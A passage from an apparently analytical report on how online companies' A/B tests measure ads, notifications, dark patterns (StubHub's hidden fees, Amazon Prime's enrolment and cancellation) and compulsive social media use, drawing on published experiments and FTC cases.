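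About 42% of the decline came from people using Pandora on fewer days, 40% from people not using it at all in the final month, and only about 18% from people listening for less time on the days when they used it. A team that tracked only minutes per session would therefore have missed more than four-fifths of the decline. Goli and colleagues suggest that outside events, such as the length of a commute, often determine how long people listen once they have started. In the model of the impulsive and reflective selves, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so it makes sense that a slow judgement about whether a service is worth having would affect visits rather than session length.

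Companies can't easily avoid such a long experiment by studying their existing logs. When Goli and colleagues tried this with the 18 million people in the control group, the estimated effect on hours was between 1.7 and 5.5 times too large, depending on the method. One reason is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad, so people who listen all day run out of ads. This makes it look as if hearing few ads causes people to listen longer.

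Even so, the long-run effect is small. If Pandora played 10% more ads per hour, people would eventually listen for about 0.7% fewer hours, and the total number of ads they heard would still rise by about 9%. A company that knew the true long-run figure and cared only about the number of ads it sold would add more. More ads also led more people to buy the ad-free version, which cost $4.99 a month, so some of the annoyance was profitable in itself. Goli and colleagues report that the later experiment pointed to a way of redistributing ads between users that would raise profits from subscriptions without lowering those from ads, though possibly at users' expense. (One of the four, David Reiley, worked for Pandora's parent company, and their agreement with its management was that they would not discuss what the results meant for its policy.)

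### LinkedIn's smaller effect

Yan and colleagues at LinkedIn found less learning. They varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile feed from three posts to nine (the usual gap was six) and assigned about a million members to each setting. Their comparison group was a version of Google's daily group. Its members, some 50 million, had a 0.42% chance of getting an unusual setting in any one session and otherwise saw the normal feed.

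More ads raised revenue but lowered both the click rate on ads and members' interactions with the feed. After three months, members who saw more ads had also learned to click on them less, but this effect was much smaller than the immediate one. The total number of interactions with ordinary posts showed no learned change. The number of different people who interacted changed over time, probably because of members who visit rarely. Daily users responded strongly at first and their response then stayed the same, while members who had not visited in the previous month took longer to reach a similar response.

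Timing may partly explain the contrast with Pandora. Most of LinkedIn's long-term effects were still growing when Yan and colleagues reported them, and most of the effect in Pandora's experiment also appeared after the first three months. The services also differ, because a reader can scroll past an ad in a feed while a listener has to sit through one. Daily users produce most of the activity, so the total can stay flat while occasional users leave, which is another reason to measure the number of users as well as their clicks.

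### Fewer notifications on Facebook

Notifications pose the same problem more directly, because their purpose is to bring people back. They also make return visits weaker evidence of value, since a notification can prompt a visit that the person may not have wanted.

*Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, describes a test in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications, chosen for their relevance. At first these users were more satisfied but visited less. The team suspected that satisfaction would eventually lead to more use, so it kept the test running for a year. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end they were using Facebook more than the other users. The team's explanation is that people who were interrupted less came back more often of their own accord.

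A company that ended this test after two weeks would have rejected a change that benefited its users and, within a year, the company itself. But the post gives no figures, so the final gain may have been tiny. The data scientists were also promoting a result that reflects well on their employer, and nobody knows how many similar tests ended with use still down.

Other Meta teams have since reduced notifications without waiting a year. Instagram used to choose notifications by the probability that the user would click on them. But someone who opens the app ten times a day will click on many notifications even though they would have opened it anyway. Meta (2022) describes a model that instead estimates how much difference a notification makes, and reports that Instagram could then send substantially fewer with no decline in engagement. Many of the earlier notifications had evidently interrupted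 people without even increasing engagement, the company's own standard.

Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes penalising notifications that repeat the same author or kind of content. Daily volume fell significantly and the click-through rate rose. The fall in volume is better evidence that users gained, because removing the least popular notifications automatically raises the click-through rate. If 100 notifications get 10 clicks and the best 50 of them get 8, sending only those 50 raises the rate from 10% to 16% while total clicks fall by a fifth.

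### Evidence that ads cost users little

If ads gradually lower people's opinion of a service, the effect should be largest where the difference in exposure has lasted longest. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users, chosen when they open their accounts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) uses this group to estimate how much the ads had harmed everyone else.

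In spring 2022, researchers surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from the group without ads. They asked each person whether they would stop using Facebook for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum from $5 to $100. Facebook later carried out a random 2% of these choices, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The median person without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the median person with ads wanted $31.04, a difference that was not statistically significant.

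This is a much better test of welfare than most companies run. It compares what people would give up rather than how long they stay, it covers years of exposure, and it never mentions ads, so it did not prompt complaints about them. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads runs from a loss of $3.06 a month to a gain of $1.25. Ads could therefore cost the median user up to a tenth of what Facebook is worth to them, but a much larger loss is unlikely. The version published in 2025 suggests that ads either bother people little or also help them, for instance by showing them products they like.

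Four of the seven authors were Meta employees with a financial interest in the company, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The other two, Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis, declared no competing interests but had received unrestricted gifts from Meta. These ties are a reason to look for weaknesses in the design, and one is that the survey appeared only in the feeds of people still using Facebook. If ads had driven some people away over the years, those people could not answer, and the remaining users with ads would be the more tolerant ones. The bias is probably modest, but it would make ads look less harmful than they are.

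People with ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this may be because ads lead people to other sites, which would not make them worse off. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) instead use the lost time to estimate what ads cost users. They analysed the same holdout group and found that ads reduced daily use by 2.0 minutes on Facebook and 0.62 minutes on Instagram. They then used a second experiment, which paid people to use the two apps less, to work out what charge would have reduced use by the same amount. By this method, ads cost the average user the equivalent of $0.70 a day on Facebook and $0.20 on Instagram.

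On Facebook that comes to about $21 a month, several times the largest loss consistent with the survey. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is an average, which heavy users pull upwards, and the other concerns the median user. The higher figure is closer to the truth if people left because the ads annoyed them, but it counts a benefit as a cost if they left because an ad had interested them. Goodman and colleagues, who produced the higher figure, had worked for Meta in the antitrust case that the US Federal Trade Commission brought against it, though Meta did not fund the paper.

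*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which university researchers recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a desktop browser extension. For some of them, the extension hid most ads, which cut the number they saw by 82%. Yet over six weeks their active time rose by only 6% and the amount of content they viewed by 9%. The effect did not grow when the extension stayed on for up to 19 weeks in total. Hiding ads also did not change how much money people wanted in return for giving up Facebook for four weeks.

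These experiments agree more closely than their headlines suggest. The table converts each estimate into the approximate effect of a 10% increase in ads:

| Experiment | Service | Exposure | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and colleagues | Pandora | About a month | −0.2% |
| Goli and colleagues | Pandora | 21 months | −0.7% |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Facebook | Six weeks | Less than −1% |
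| Goodman and colleagues | Facebook | Up to nine years | −0.9% |
| Goodman and colleagues | Instagram | Years | −0.4% |

Pandora's long-run figure is three times its short-run figure but no larger than Facebook's. On Facebook, the effect seems to have nearly reached its long-run size within weeks. This may be because people notice at once when nearly all the ads disappear, but need months to notice one more ad an hour. If so, user learning matters most for small changes, which are the kind companies usually test.

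Low sensitivity to ads can also be bad for users, because a company can then show more ads without reducing use much. Goodman and colleagues ask why Meta doesn't do so. Two of their possible answers don't depend on how much ads annoy the people who see them: network effects, since each person who leaves makes the service less attractive to others, and the advertising market, where showing more ads may lower their price.

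### Better ads and worse ads

In another part of their experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept the number of ads the same but replaced each ad with one Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Clicks on ads fell sharply, and in the long run people spent 13% less time on Facebook and viewed 13% less content. Replacing the ads with less relevant ones had a larger effect on use than removing most of them, which fits Google's finding that people respond to the quality of the ads they have seen.

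Search ads can be useful, because someone searching for a plumber may be glad to see an ad for one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a field experiment by Sahni and Zhang (2024) in which a search engine showed some users 17% fewer ads. The users who saw more ads said they were more satisfied. According to Goli and colleagues, prominent ads also increased use of the search engine. Higher use alone would be weak evidence that the ads helped users, since broken results once raised both searches and ad clicks at Bing, but the users' reported satisfaction also suggests a benefit. A rule of always showing fewer ads could therefore make some services worse.

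Gwern's test of banner ads found far more harm than the large platforms' experiments. From January to October 2017, Gwern switched the ads on a personal website on and off at random in two-day blocks and compared total traffic. Ads reduced traffic by an estimated 9.7%, or about 14% if every visitor had seen them, while earning roughly $30 a month. Randomising days instead of people can capture effects that ordinary tests miss, such as readers being less willing to share a page that carries ads. But this was one unusual website, its traffic varied a great deal from day to day, and time-zone differences meant that some visitors saw ads on days that were supposed to have none. The 14% estimate also depends heavily on a statistical model. Other small publishers have reason to run the test themselves, but this result is a weak guide to what they would find.

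### Measuring trust

Companies often justify long experiments as a way to protect users' trust, but few experiments measure trust itself. The experiments mainly measure clicks, hours, visits, satisfaction and sums of money. These may reflect whether people expect the service to treat them well, but each can also change for other reasons.

Ad blindness is perhaps the closest substitute for a direct measure of trust. People who have followed misleading ads expect the next one to mislead them too, and Google can measure this change precisely. However, it only reflects trust in ads, and someone can distrust every ad on Google and still rely on its search results.

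Opting out is a stronger signal, because it takes effort. People block ads (as around 60% of visitors to Gwern's site did), pay to remove them, or turn notifications off. These decisions are rare on any one day, so a short test can easily miss them, but they last, so the losses add up. Suppose that extra notifications lead 0.1% of the remaining recipients to switch them off each week. The company loses 0.2% of recipients after two weeks and about 5% after a year. Whether it notices depends on how it judges what users want. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* explains that Facebook predicts how likely someone is to want a notification partly from how many of that type they have clicked on before. This treats a click as evidence that the person wanted the notification, though it may show only that the notification got their attention.

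The clearest sign of dissatisfaction is users leaving altogether, but it comes too late for the company to act on, and they may have left for an unrelated reason. Researchers can measure trust directly with surveys, but these usually reach only current users, and most measure satisfaction instead. Different measures can also give conflicting results. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues made ads less relevant, people used Facebook less but valued access to it as much as before.

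### When users learn that they were tested

A company can also lose trust just because people learn about its experiments. The best-known case is a study of emotional contagion by Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, which *PNAS* published in June 2014. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had altered the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones in their own posts, and the reverse happened in the other group. The effects were tiny, at most about one word in a thousand.

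The experiment had a small effect but provoked a large public reaction. Critics objected that Facebook had tried to change people's moods without asking them, and that agreeing to a website's terms of use is not informed consent. *PNAS* published an expression of concern, in which it wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining consent and letting people opt out. Kramer replied that the team had wanted to check a common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and that Facebook had also been concerned that friends' negativity might put people off visiting. The study thus addressed both users' wellbeing and the company's interest in use. People who had never heard of A/B tests also learned from it that their feeds were not a neutral record of what their friends had posted.

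Defenders of the study pointed out that Facebook changed its ranking all the time, and that nobody would have protested if it had made the same change for everyone without measuring the result. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often thought it inappropriate to compare two policies in a randomised experiment, even when they found it acceptable to impose either policy on everyone. If users think this way, a company that tests its changes and publishes the results will attract more blame than one that makes changes without testing them.

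Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn reached a different conclusion about companies in *Critical Condition* (2020). Their participants found an experiment no less acceptable than the worst policy it contained. They accepted a test if they accepted every version in it, even if the test involved deception or a lack of consent. On this account, people were angry with Facebook for hiding their friends' cheerful posts, and would have objected even if this had not been part of an experiment.

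The two studies reach different results partly because they use different standards. Meyer and colleagues compared ratings of an experiment with ratings of each policy across the whole group, while Mislavsky and colleagues emphasised the least popular version, which some people in any experiment will get. Both asked people to judge hypothetical cases, so neither can show whether users who discover a real test trust or use the company less a year later. The difference matters to companies because secrecy protects their reputation if people dislike experiments as such, but if people dislike what the experiments do to them, companies would do better to stop testing versions they would be embarrassed to explain.

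## How testing selects manipulative interface design

A team can unintentionally choose a sign-up page that works because people misread it. Suppose a subscription service tests two versions of its page on 1,000 visitors each. The first version says clearly that the free trial turns into a paid subscription, and 50 people sign up, all of them deliberately. The second says so in smaller type below the button, because the designer wanted a tidier page. Again 50 people sign up deliberately, but another 15 sign up thinking they are only choosing free delivery. The team sees 30% more sign-ups and has no reason to suspect that anyone made a mistake.

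Testing more versions makes such a result more likely. The number of people who want a subscription depends mainly on its price and what it includes, which are the same on every version of the page. The wording and layout may have more influence on how many people misunderstand the offer. If so, a team that tries twenty wordings and keeps the one with the most sign-ups will tend to pick one of the most confusing. (A clearer page can also win, for example if people had been giving up on the old one because they couldn't work out how to pay.)

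A longer test helps only if people can correct their mistakes. If 10 of the 15 accidental subscribers cancel when they notice the first charge, the confusing page still has 55 subscribers, 10% more than the clear one. If another team has made cancelling harder and only 5 cancel, the confusing page has 60 subscribers, 20% more than the clear one. The number of subscribers who stay is normally a reasonable check on whether people wanted to subscribe, but not when the company also tests ways to keep them from leaving.

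### What dark patterns do to a decision

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2009. A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users to choices they would not make if they were informed and not under pressure. The main types interfere with different parts of a decision.

A shop that hides costs leaves out a compulsory fee until the last page, so people compare the wrong prices and have already spent time on the purchase when they see the right one. Obstruction makes one option slower or harder than the other, as when people can join a service with a click but have to phone to leave it. Trick wording gets people to choose something they don't intend, for instance by offering "Cancel" and "Continue" to someone who is trying to cancel a subscription. False urgency, such as a countdown that starts again when it runs out, discourages people from looking elsewhere.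 Preselecting an option means that people agree to it unless they change it.

Companies can combine manipulative designs. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) gives an example from the retailer Best Buy. People who clicked "unsubscribe" in a marketing email reached a page with three options, and Best Buy had already ticked the one for receiving all its emails. Anyone who clicked "submit" without changing the selection stayed on the list.

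Luguri and Strahilevitz also cite a 2019 survey by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, who used software to scan more than 11,000 popular shopping sites and found dark patterns on over 11% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the software could not detect some types, such as repeated nagging. The most popular sites were the most likely to use dark patterns, perhaps because they have enough visitors to test many designs, though they also differ from less popular sites in other ways.

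### Why the mild version matters most

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) ran a large experiment on a representative sample of American consumers. They told all participants that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan, and randomly varied what people had to do to decline it. The control group had a neutral choice, a second group faced mild dark patterns, and a third faced aggressive ones.

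People who saw the mild designs were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled in the plan as the control group, which was given a neutral choice, and those who saw the aggressive designs were almost four times as likely. Luguri and Strahilevitz call the plan "dubious", so the designs were probably not helping people discover something they needed.

The aggressive designs provoked a strong backlash, while the mild ones generally did not. A company that uses complaints or lost customers as guardrail metrics might therefore well reject the aggressive version, but would probably release the mild one. These guardrails detect manipulation only when people notice it and object to it. If a company tests many designs, those that raise sign-ups and pass the guardrails will include the ones that mislead people without annoying them. Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that the case for legal intervention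 is strongest for mild dark patterns, because companies can profit from them without losing customers' goodwill.

Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild designs than well-educated people. A team that looks only at total sign-ups would miss this difference, even if a design misled 2% of graduates and 10% of everyone else.

### StubHub's late fees

From January 2014, StubHub, a site where people resell event tickets, included all fees in the prices it showed. In August 2015, it tested hiding the fees, about 15% of the ticket price, until checkout for a randomly assigned half of its American visitors. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results for several million visitors over about ten days in *Price Salience and Product Choice*.

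StubHub visitors who saw the fees late spent almost 21% more than those who saw them from the start. They were 14% more likely to buy anything, and those who bought spent about 5% more, mostly because they chose better seats. StubHub had been using the clearer design for more than a year and a half. Once the test had measured how much revenue that design lost, the company switched the whole site to showing fees late on 1 September.

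People who first saw prices without the fee were 19% more likely to click on a ticket. When they saw the full price at checkout, they were 45% less likely to buy than people who had seen it from the start, but so many more of them reached checkout that total purchases still rose. Someone with $100 to spend might choose a $100 ticket and find at checkout that it costs $115. That person could go back and look for an $87 ticket, which would come to about $100 with the fee, but fewer than a quarter of people went back.

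StubHub's defence would be that everyone saw the full price before paying and could leave with one click. This is the revealed preference argument again, and random assignment is a problem for it. The two groups must have wanted much the same things on average, but they bought different tickets, so their purchases can't both show what people wanted. The group that saw the fees early chose with better information, so its purchases are the better guide. By that standard, the other group spent too much, though its loss was smaller than the 21% because some of the extra money bought better seats.

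Experience with the site reduced the effect only slightly. Showing fees late raised spending by 15% among visitors who had been to the site at least ten times, compared with about 22% among new visitors. When the whole site switched to showing fees late, buyers who had already seen this during the test spent as much as buyers seeing it for the first time, so they had apparently not learned to allow for the fee.

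Customers did not leave, either. Buyers who had been shown fees late in the purchase were 3.3% less likely than other buyers to stop using StubHub over the next 12 months, perhaps because a purchase also taught them that the site was reliable. People who had logged in before the test showed no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because StubHub showed fees late to everyone from September, so the comparison measures only the effect of seeing them that way about ten days earlier. But the company would have seen only these results. Some Pandora listeners left because of extra ads, but people who don't realise that a design has led them to overspend have no reason to leave, however long the test runs.

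Hiding fees until checkout does not always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter on more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema. When the surcharge for 3D films was hidden until checkout, more people started to buy a ticket, but more of them dropped out when they saw the total, and the two effects cancelled out. Someone going to the cinema usually has one film in mind and can easily decide whether it is worth the extra. On StubHub, every ticket is different, and people who want to compare full prices have to work out the fee for each one or go through the checkout again. A cinema that tested hiding the surcharge would have had no commercial reason to keep doing it.

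Competition may have made things worse for StubHub's customers, since Ticketmaster and other sites also added their fees late. A site that lists a ticket at $115 looks more expensive than one that lists the same ticket at $100 and adds $15 later. A rule that applies to every seller removes this disadvantage. Since 12 May 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission's Fees Rule has required anyone selling tickets to live events to show the total price from the start, more prominently than any other price.

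The FTC alleges that StubHub still left out mandatory fees in the days after the rule took effect, just before the National Football League announced its schedule. In April 2026 the company agreed to pay $10 million, which will go to people who bought tickets from 12 to 14 May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Stubhub to Pay $10 Million in FTC Ticket Prices Case* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, accused the company of choosing to "slow-walk compliance". StubHub fixed the problem within a day of receiving a warning letter, according to a statement by Ferguson in Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to pay 10 million for failing to disclose full price* (2026), so the obstacle was evidently not technical.

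### Telling manipulation from good design

All successful design changes what people do, so a rise in sign-ups does not prove manipulation. Luguri and Strahilevitz propose that the law should treat a dark pattern as unlawful in itself if it more than doubles the rate of acceptance compared with a neutral design. Their reasoning is that if 10 people in 100 accept a neutral offer and 21 accept the redesigned one, more than half of the 21 probably accepted because of the design.

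They acknowledge that this rule would miss many cases and want courts to weigh costs and benefits in the rest. Showing fees late raised StubHub's purchases by 14%, far short of doubling them, but the extra revenue was enough for StubHub to change its whole site. If more than half of people accept the neutral offer, no design can double the rate, however deceptive it is.

In *The transaction test* (2026), Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues object to judging a design by how much it changes behaviour. If a new contract would be cheaper for most customers but they stay on the old one out of habit, making the new contract the default would change behaviour a great deal and leave most people better off. Their transaction test instead measures whether a design makes people act against their own preferences more often than a plain design does.

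To test a design, researchers first find out how much a person values a product feature. They then offer that person one version with the feature and one without it, at prices that make one version clearly the better choice. For example, if someone values keeping their data private at €4, and a package that sells their data is only €1.50 cheaper, choosing that package is a mistake by their own standard. The researchers count these mistakes under a plain design and the tested design, and attribute the difference to the design.

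In the first of two experiments, 7,430 people in six European countries said what data protection was worth to them and then chose between two entertainment packages. People face a similar decision with cookie banners, where they have to weigh their privacy against getting what they came for. Among people who had time to think, 38% chose inconsistently with their stated preferences when they saw the plain design, compared with 47% when they saw dark patterns. The most effective dark pattern put the data terms behind three dots that people had to click, which raised inconsistent choices by 12 percentage points.

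The second experiment, on 409 people in Italy, assigned each person a value for data protection instead of asking for one, and paid them according to how well they chose. It also tested the same emotive design, with a coloured button and a catchy label, in two directions:

| Design | Chose against their assigned values | Average earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36% | 4.1 |
| Data terms hidden behind three dots | 79% | 2.9 |
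| Emotive design promoting the package that sells data | 53% | 3.5 |
| Emotive design promoting the package that protects data | 21% | No significant change from plain |

An ordinary A/B test would show only that both emotive designs changed behaviour by a similar amount. The transaction test also shows that one design increased mistakes while the other reduced them. The benefit of the second design is less certain than Bogliacino and colleagues suggest, though, because it did not significantly increase people's earnings.

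Some results conflict with common assumptions about who is vulnerable. In the first experiment, people under time pressure made more mistakes than others with the plain design (45%), but dark patterns added only about 5 points. Bogliacino and colleagues suspect that hurrying had already led to mistakes among the people whom the dark patterns would otherwise have misled. More educated participants chose inconsistently slightly more often, whereas in the American experiment less educated people were more susceptible to dark patterns. The two findings may be compatible, since the European figure covers mistakes under all the designs, including the plain one. Asking people to confirm their choice, a common remedy, made no significant difference.

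More than a third of people chose "wrongly" even with the plain design. Many of these choices probably reflect inattention, or how hard it is to put a price on privacy, so the test can't show that any one person was misled. The difference between designs is more reliable, because the researchers assigned the designs at random. But the amounts of money were small, and people may take more care over a real contract.

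The test fits existing law fairly closely. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers deceptive or coercive practices that lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and gives vulnerable consumers extra protection. US law treats a practice as unfair if it causes a loss that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Both standards depend on what people would have done without the practice. Luguri and Strahilevitz point out that nobody can know this when the seller is a door-to-door salesperson. An online company can find out by showing a random half of its visitors a page without the practice.

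### What Amazon knew about Prime

The fullest public account of how a company handled such knowledge concerns Amazon Prime. The subscription includes fast delivery and video, and costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the United States. In its *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), the FTC accuses Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent. The complaint draws on internal documents, but it presents only the FTC's case, and the two sides settled during the trial, before the jury reached a verdict.

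Amazon shoppers who were not Prime members had to get past at least one offer to join before placing an order. In one version, a large orange button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" enrolled them in Prime. To decline, they had to find a less conspicuous link stating that they did not want fast, free shipping. Someone who only wanted their parcel soon could easily press the button without realising that it started a subscription.

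Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by its number of subscribers, including people who had joined by accident. According to the FTC, the company knew about them. Its documents often mention "accidental" sign-ups, and in a survey in early 2019 some people who were cancelling said they had never meant to join. In September 2020 Amazon estimated how many subscribers did not know they had subscribed. One employee complained to an executive that the company was ignoring a "simple and obvious lack of information but applauding a business gain".

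The FTC alleges that at a meeting in June 2019, Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice-president at Amazon, told staff not to address unwanted sign-ups unless they could maintain subscription numbers. Facebook set a similar condition for changes to its ranking. Amazon's condition was almost impossible to meet. In the example at the start of this section, 15 of the 65 sign-ups were mistakes, so preventing them all would cut sign-ups by 23%. The loss from correcting a design grows with the number of people it has misled. The FTC says Amazon made some changes that would have reduced unwanted sign-ups, but executives decided to reverse them in December 2020. In an internal memo, Amazon rejected "clarifying" the process because it would cause a "shock" to business performance.

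People could sign up for Amazon Prime with one or two clicks, but from 2016 to 2023 they had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel online. Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. Several of its buttons took people out of the process without cancelling their subscription. Staff developed simpler versions, but executives did not adopt them. Amazon changed the process in about April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

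The case went to trial on 22 September 2025, and the two sides settled on the fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion. The FTC estimates that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million people, so the refunds average about $43 each. The $2.5 billion total is about a tenth of Prime's annual subscription revenue. Amazon must now provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms during sign-up, and let people cancel easily by the same method they used to join.

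Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither Amazon nor its executives admitted guilt. Amazon said it works "incredibly hard to make it clear and simple" for customers to join or cancel.

### Tests, targets and intent

Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers *knowingly* confuse or manipulate people, so the tidier sign-up page in the first example becomes a dark pattern only when somebody on the team realises why it won. Selection can produce such designs without anyone intending to manipulate users, so intent explains why they last better than it explains how they arise. If the FTC's account is right, Amazon's executives had known about the accidental sign-ups for years and kept the design that produced them.

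Manipulative design results more from the target a company chooses than from testing. A company that counts every sign-up as a success will favour confusing pages whether it finds them by experiment or by copying its competitors. But testing also contributes, because companies can use it to find effective designs that nobody would have thought of and to measure exactly how much money they would lose by being clearer. Without the 2015 test, StubHub might have kept showing full prices upfront out of a general belief that customers liked them.

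A better target would count only informed sign-ups, and it is not hard to construct. A subscription service could ask a few hundred new subscribers from each version, a week after they joined, whether they have a subscription and what it costs. If 23% of those on the confusing page don't know, 200 answers would be enough to estimate that share to within about six percentage points. The true figure could be higher, because people who don't know they have subscribed may be the least likely to open the survey. Under this target, the clear and confusing pages in the example would tie at 50 each. Amazon's surveys and estimates suggest that the company already had much of this information, but its managers did not use it to decide which design to keep.

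Late fees need a different check, because StubHub's buyers knew by the end what they had paid. The harm was that they might have bought something else if they had seen the full price sooner, which can only be measured by comparing them with a group given the clear design. StubHub's experiment already included this group, and its managers and the economists were looking at the same results. The company could read the 21% difference as a gain in revenue, but it also measured how far the late fees had distorted what people spent.

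## Compulsive use and wellbeing

Whether raising an engagement metric harms people depends partly on how much of the time it counts they would rather have spent on something else. The metric counts every minute the same. Finding out whether someone wanted to spend two hours on social media is harder than finding out whether new subscribers know what they signed up for, because nobody deceived the social media user, and their answer may be different the next morning.

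Many people say they want to use their smartphones less. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran a field experiment on about 2,000 American adults, which they summarise in *Digital addiction* (2026). At the start, more than half of participants thought they used their smartphones too much, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. But about 42% wanted no change, and most thought their phones made their lives better.

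It costs nothing to say such things, and people also say they should exercise more, so the three economists looked for evidence in behaviour. They treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today makes people use more of it later, and self-control problems, where people plan to cut down but don't when the time comes. A habit need not be harmful, since it may come from learning to use something well. But if people already use a product more than they mean to, habit makes the excess grow. (DSM-5, the main diagnostic manual in American psychiatry, lists gambling disorder but not social media addiction.)

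### Paying people to cut down, and letting them set limits

Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this time. This group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than people who were never paid, which is evidence of habit formation.

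The size of the first effect also suggests that people didn't value those hours very highly, since they gave up more than a third of their time for $2.50 an hour.

To measure self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to do so, 89% set limits. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and the effect held steady for 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they could stop whenever they liked.

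This is a problem for the revealed preference argument, because the same people opened the apps every day and also chose to block them. Their decision to set a limit seems the better guide to what they want on reflection, because they made it when they weren't scrolling.

Allcott and colleagues also varied how easily people could override a limit. Some could extend it at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. The reasoning behind the delay is that temptation may fade quickly, so people deciding whether to use an app a few minutes from now will choose more like they would have in advance. A delay also lets them use the app when they need it. The tools built into most phones, such as Apple's Screen Time, let people override a limit immediately.

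### How much of the time is unwanted

The researchers put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 of about 155 minutes a day. The estimate was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%.

The 31% depends on the model, which estimates how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. The limits removed less than half as much time. One likely reason is that participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, so some probably set their limits too high. But the researchers also helped people set limits that matched their own ideal, and think the effect would have been smaller without this help. A cautious reader might put the unwanted share between the 16% that the limits removed and the model's 31%.

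The experiment is also dated, since it took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before short videos had spread to most platforms. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, so the experiment did not directly test effects on children, although the effects were similar among participants under 30. The sample was not representative of the American population, and adjusting it to match raises the estimate.

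Even if the 31% estimate were exactly right, it would not be the share of use that companies caused by optimising for engagement. People also watch more television and eat more junk food than they mean to, and an app that nobody had A/B tested might still be hard to put down. Allcott and colleagues compare social media to gambling apps, which companies also refine continually through A/B tests, but their experiment did not vary how heavily an app had been optimised.

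### What happens to people who cut down or leave

If much of this time is unwanted, people should feel better when they get it back. Allcott and colleagues report the effects on wellbeing in their own experiment and in two others Allcott led, in which people deactivated their accounts. The later of these two took place around the 2020 US election.

| What people did | For how long | Effect on wellbeing index (SD) |
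|---|---|---|
| Set their own limits (use fell 16%) | Up to six weeks before the survey | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Took payment to cut down (use fell 39%) | Three weeks | +0.09 |
| Deactivated Facebook (published 2020) | Four weeks | +0.09 |
| Deactivated Facebook or Instagram (published 2025) | Five additional weeks | About +0.05 |

An effect of 0.09 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and one of 0.05 SD would move them to the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the larger effect is 25–40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. That is a worthwhile gain from using social media less, but far too small to suggest that it makes most adults miserable.

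In the 2020 experiment, the gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant. Participants also reported fewer signs of compulsive use, such as losing sleep or using their phones for longer than they intended. These results are all self-reported, and participants who have agreed to spend less time on social media may expect to feel better and answer accordingly.

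Cutting use by 39% improved wellbeing as much as leaving Facebook completely did in the earlier experiment. The two studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison. But if the pattern is real, much of the harm may come from the hours that people value least, and a service could remove that harm without losing what people come for.

### Why people still want to be paid to leave

In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median user wanted about $31 to give up Facebook for a month. People may want this much even if they feel slightly better without Facebook, because a wellbeing survey doesn't capture everything they value. Someone may miss using Facebook to hear about local events or sell furniture without being any less happy. People may also not know that they would feel better, just as many Google users underrated Bing until researchers paid them to try it.

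People can also use a product too much and still gain from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. These figures rest on simplifying assumptions, but overuse would have to be much more costly than estimated to cancel out the benefits.

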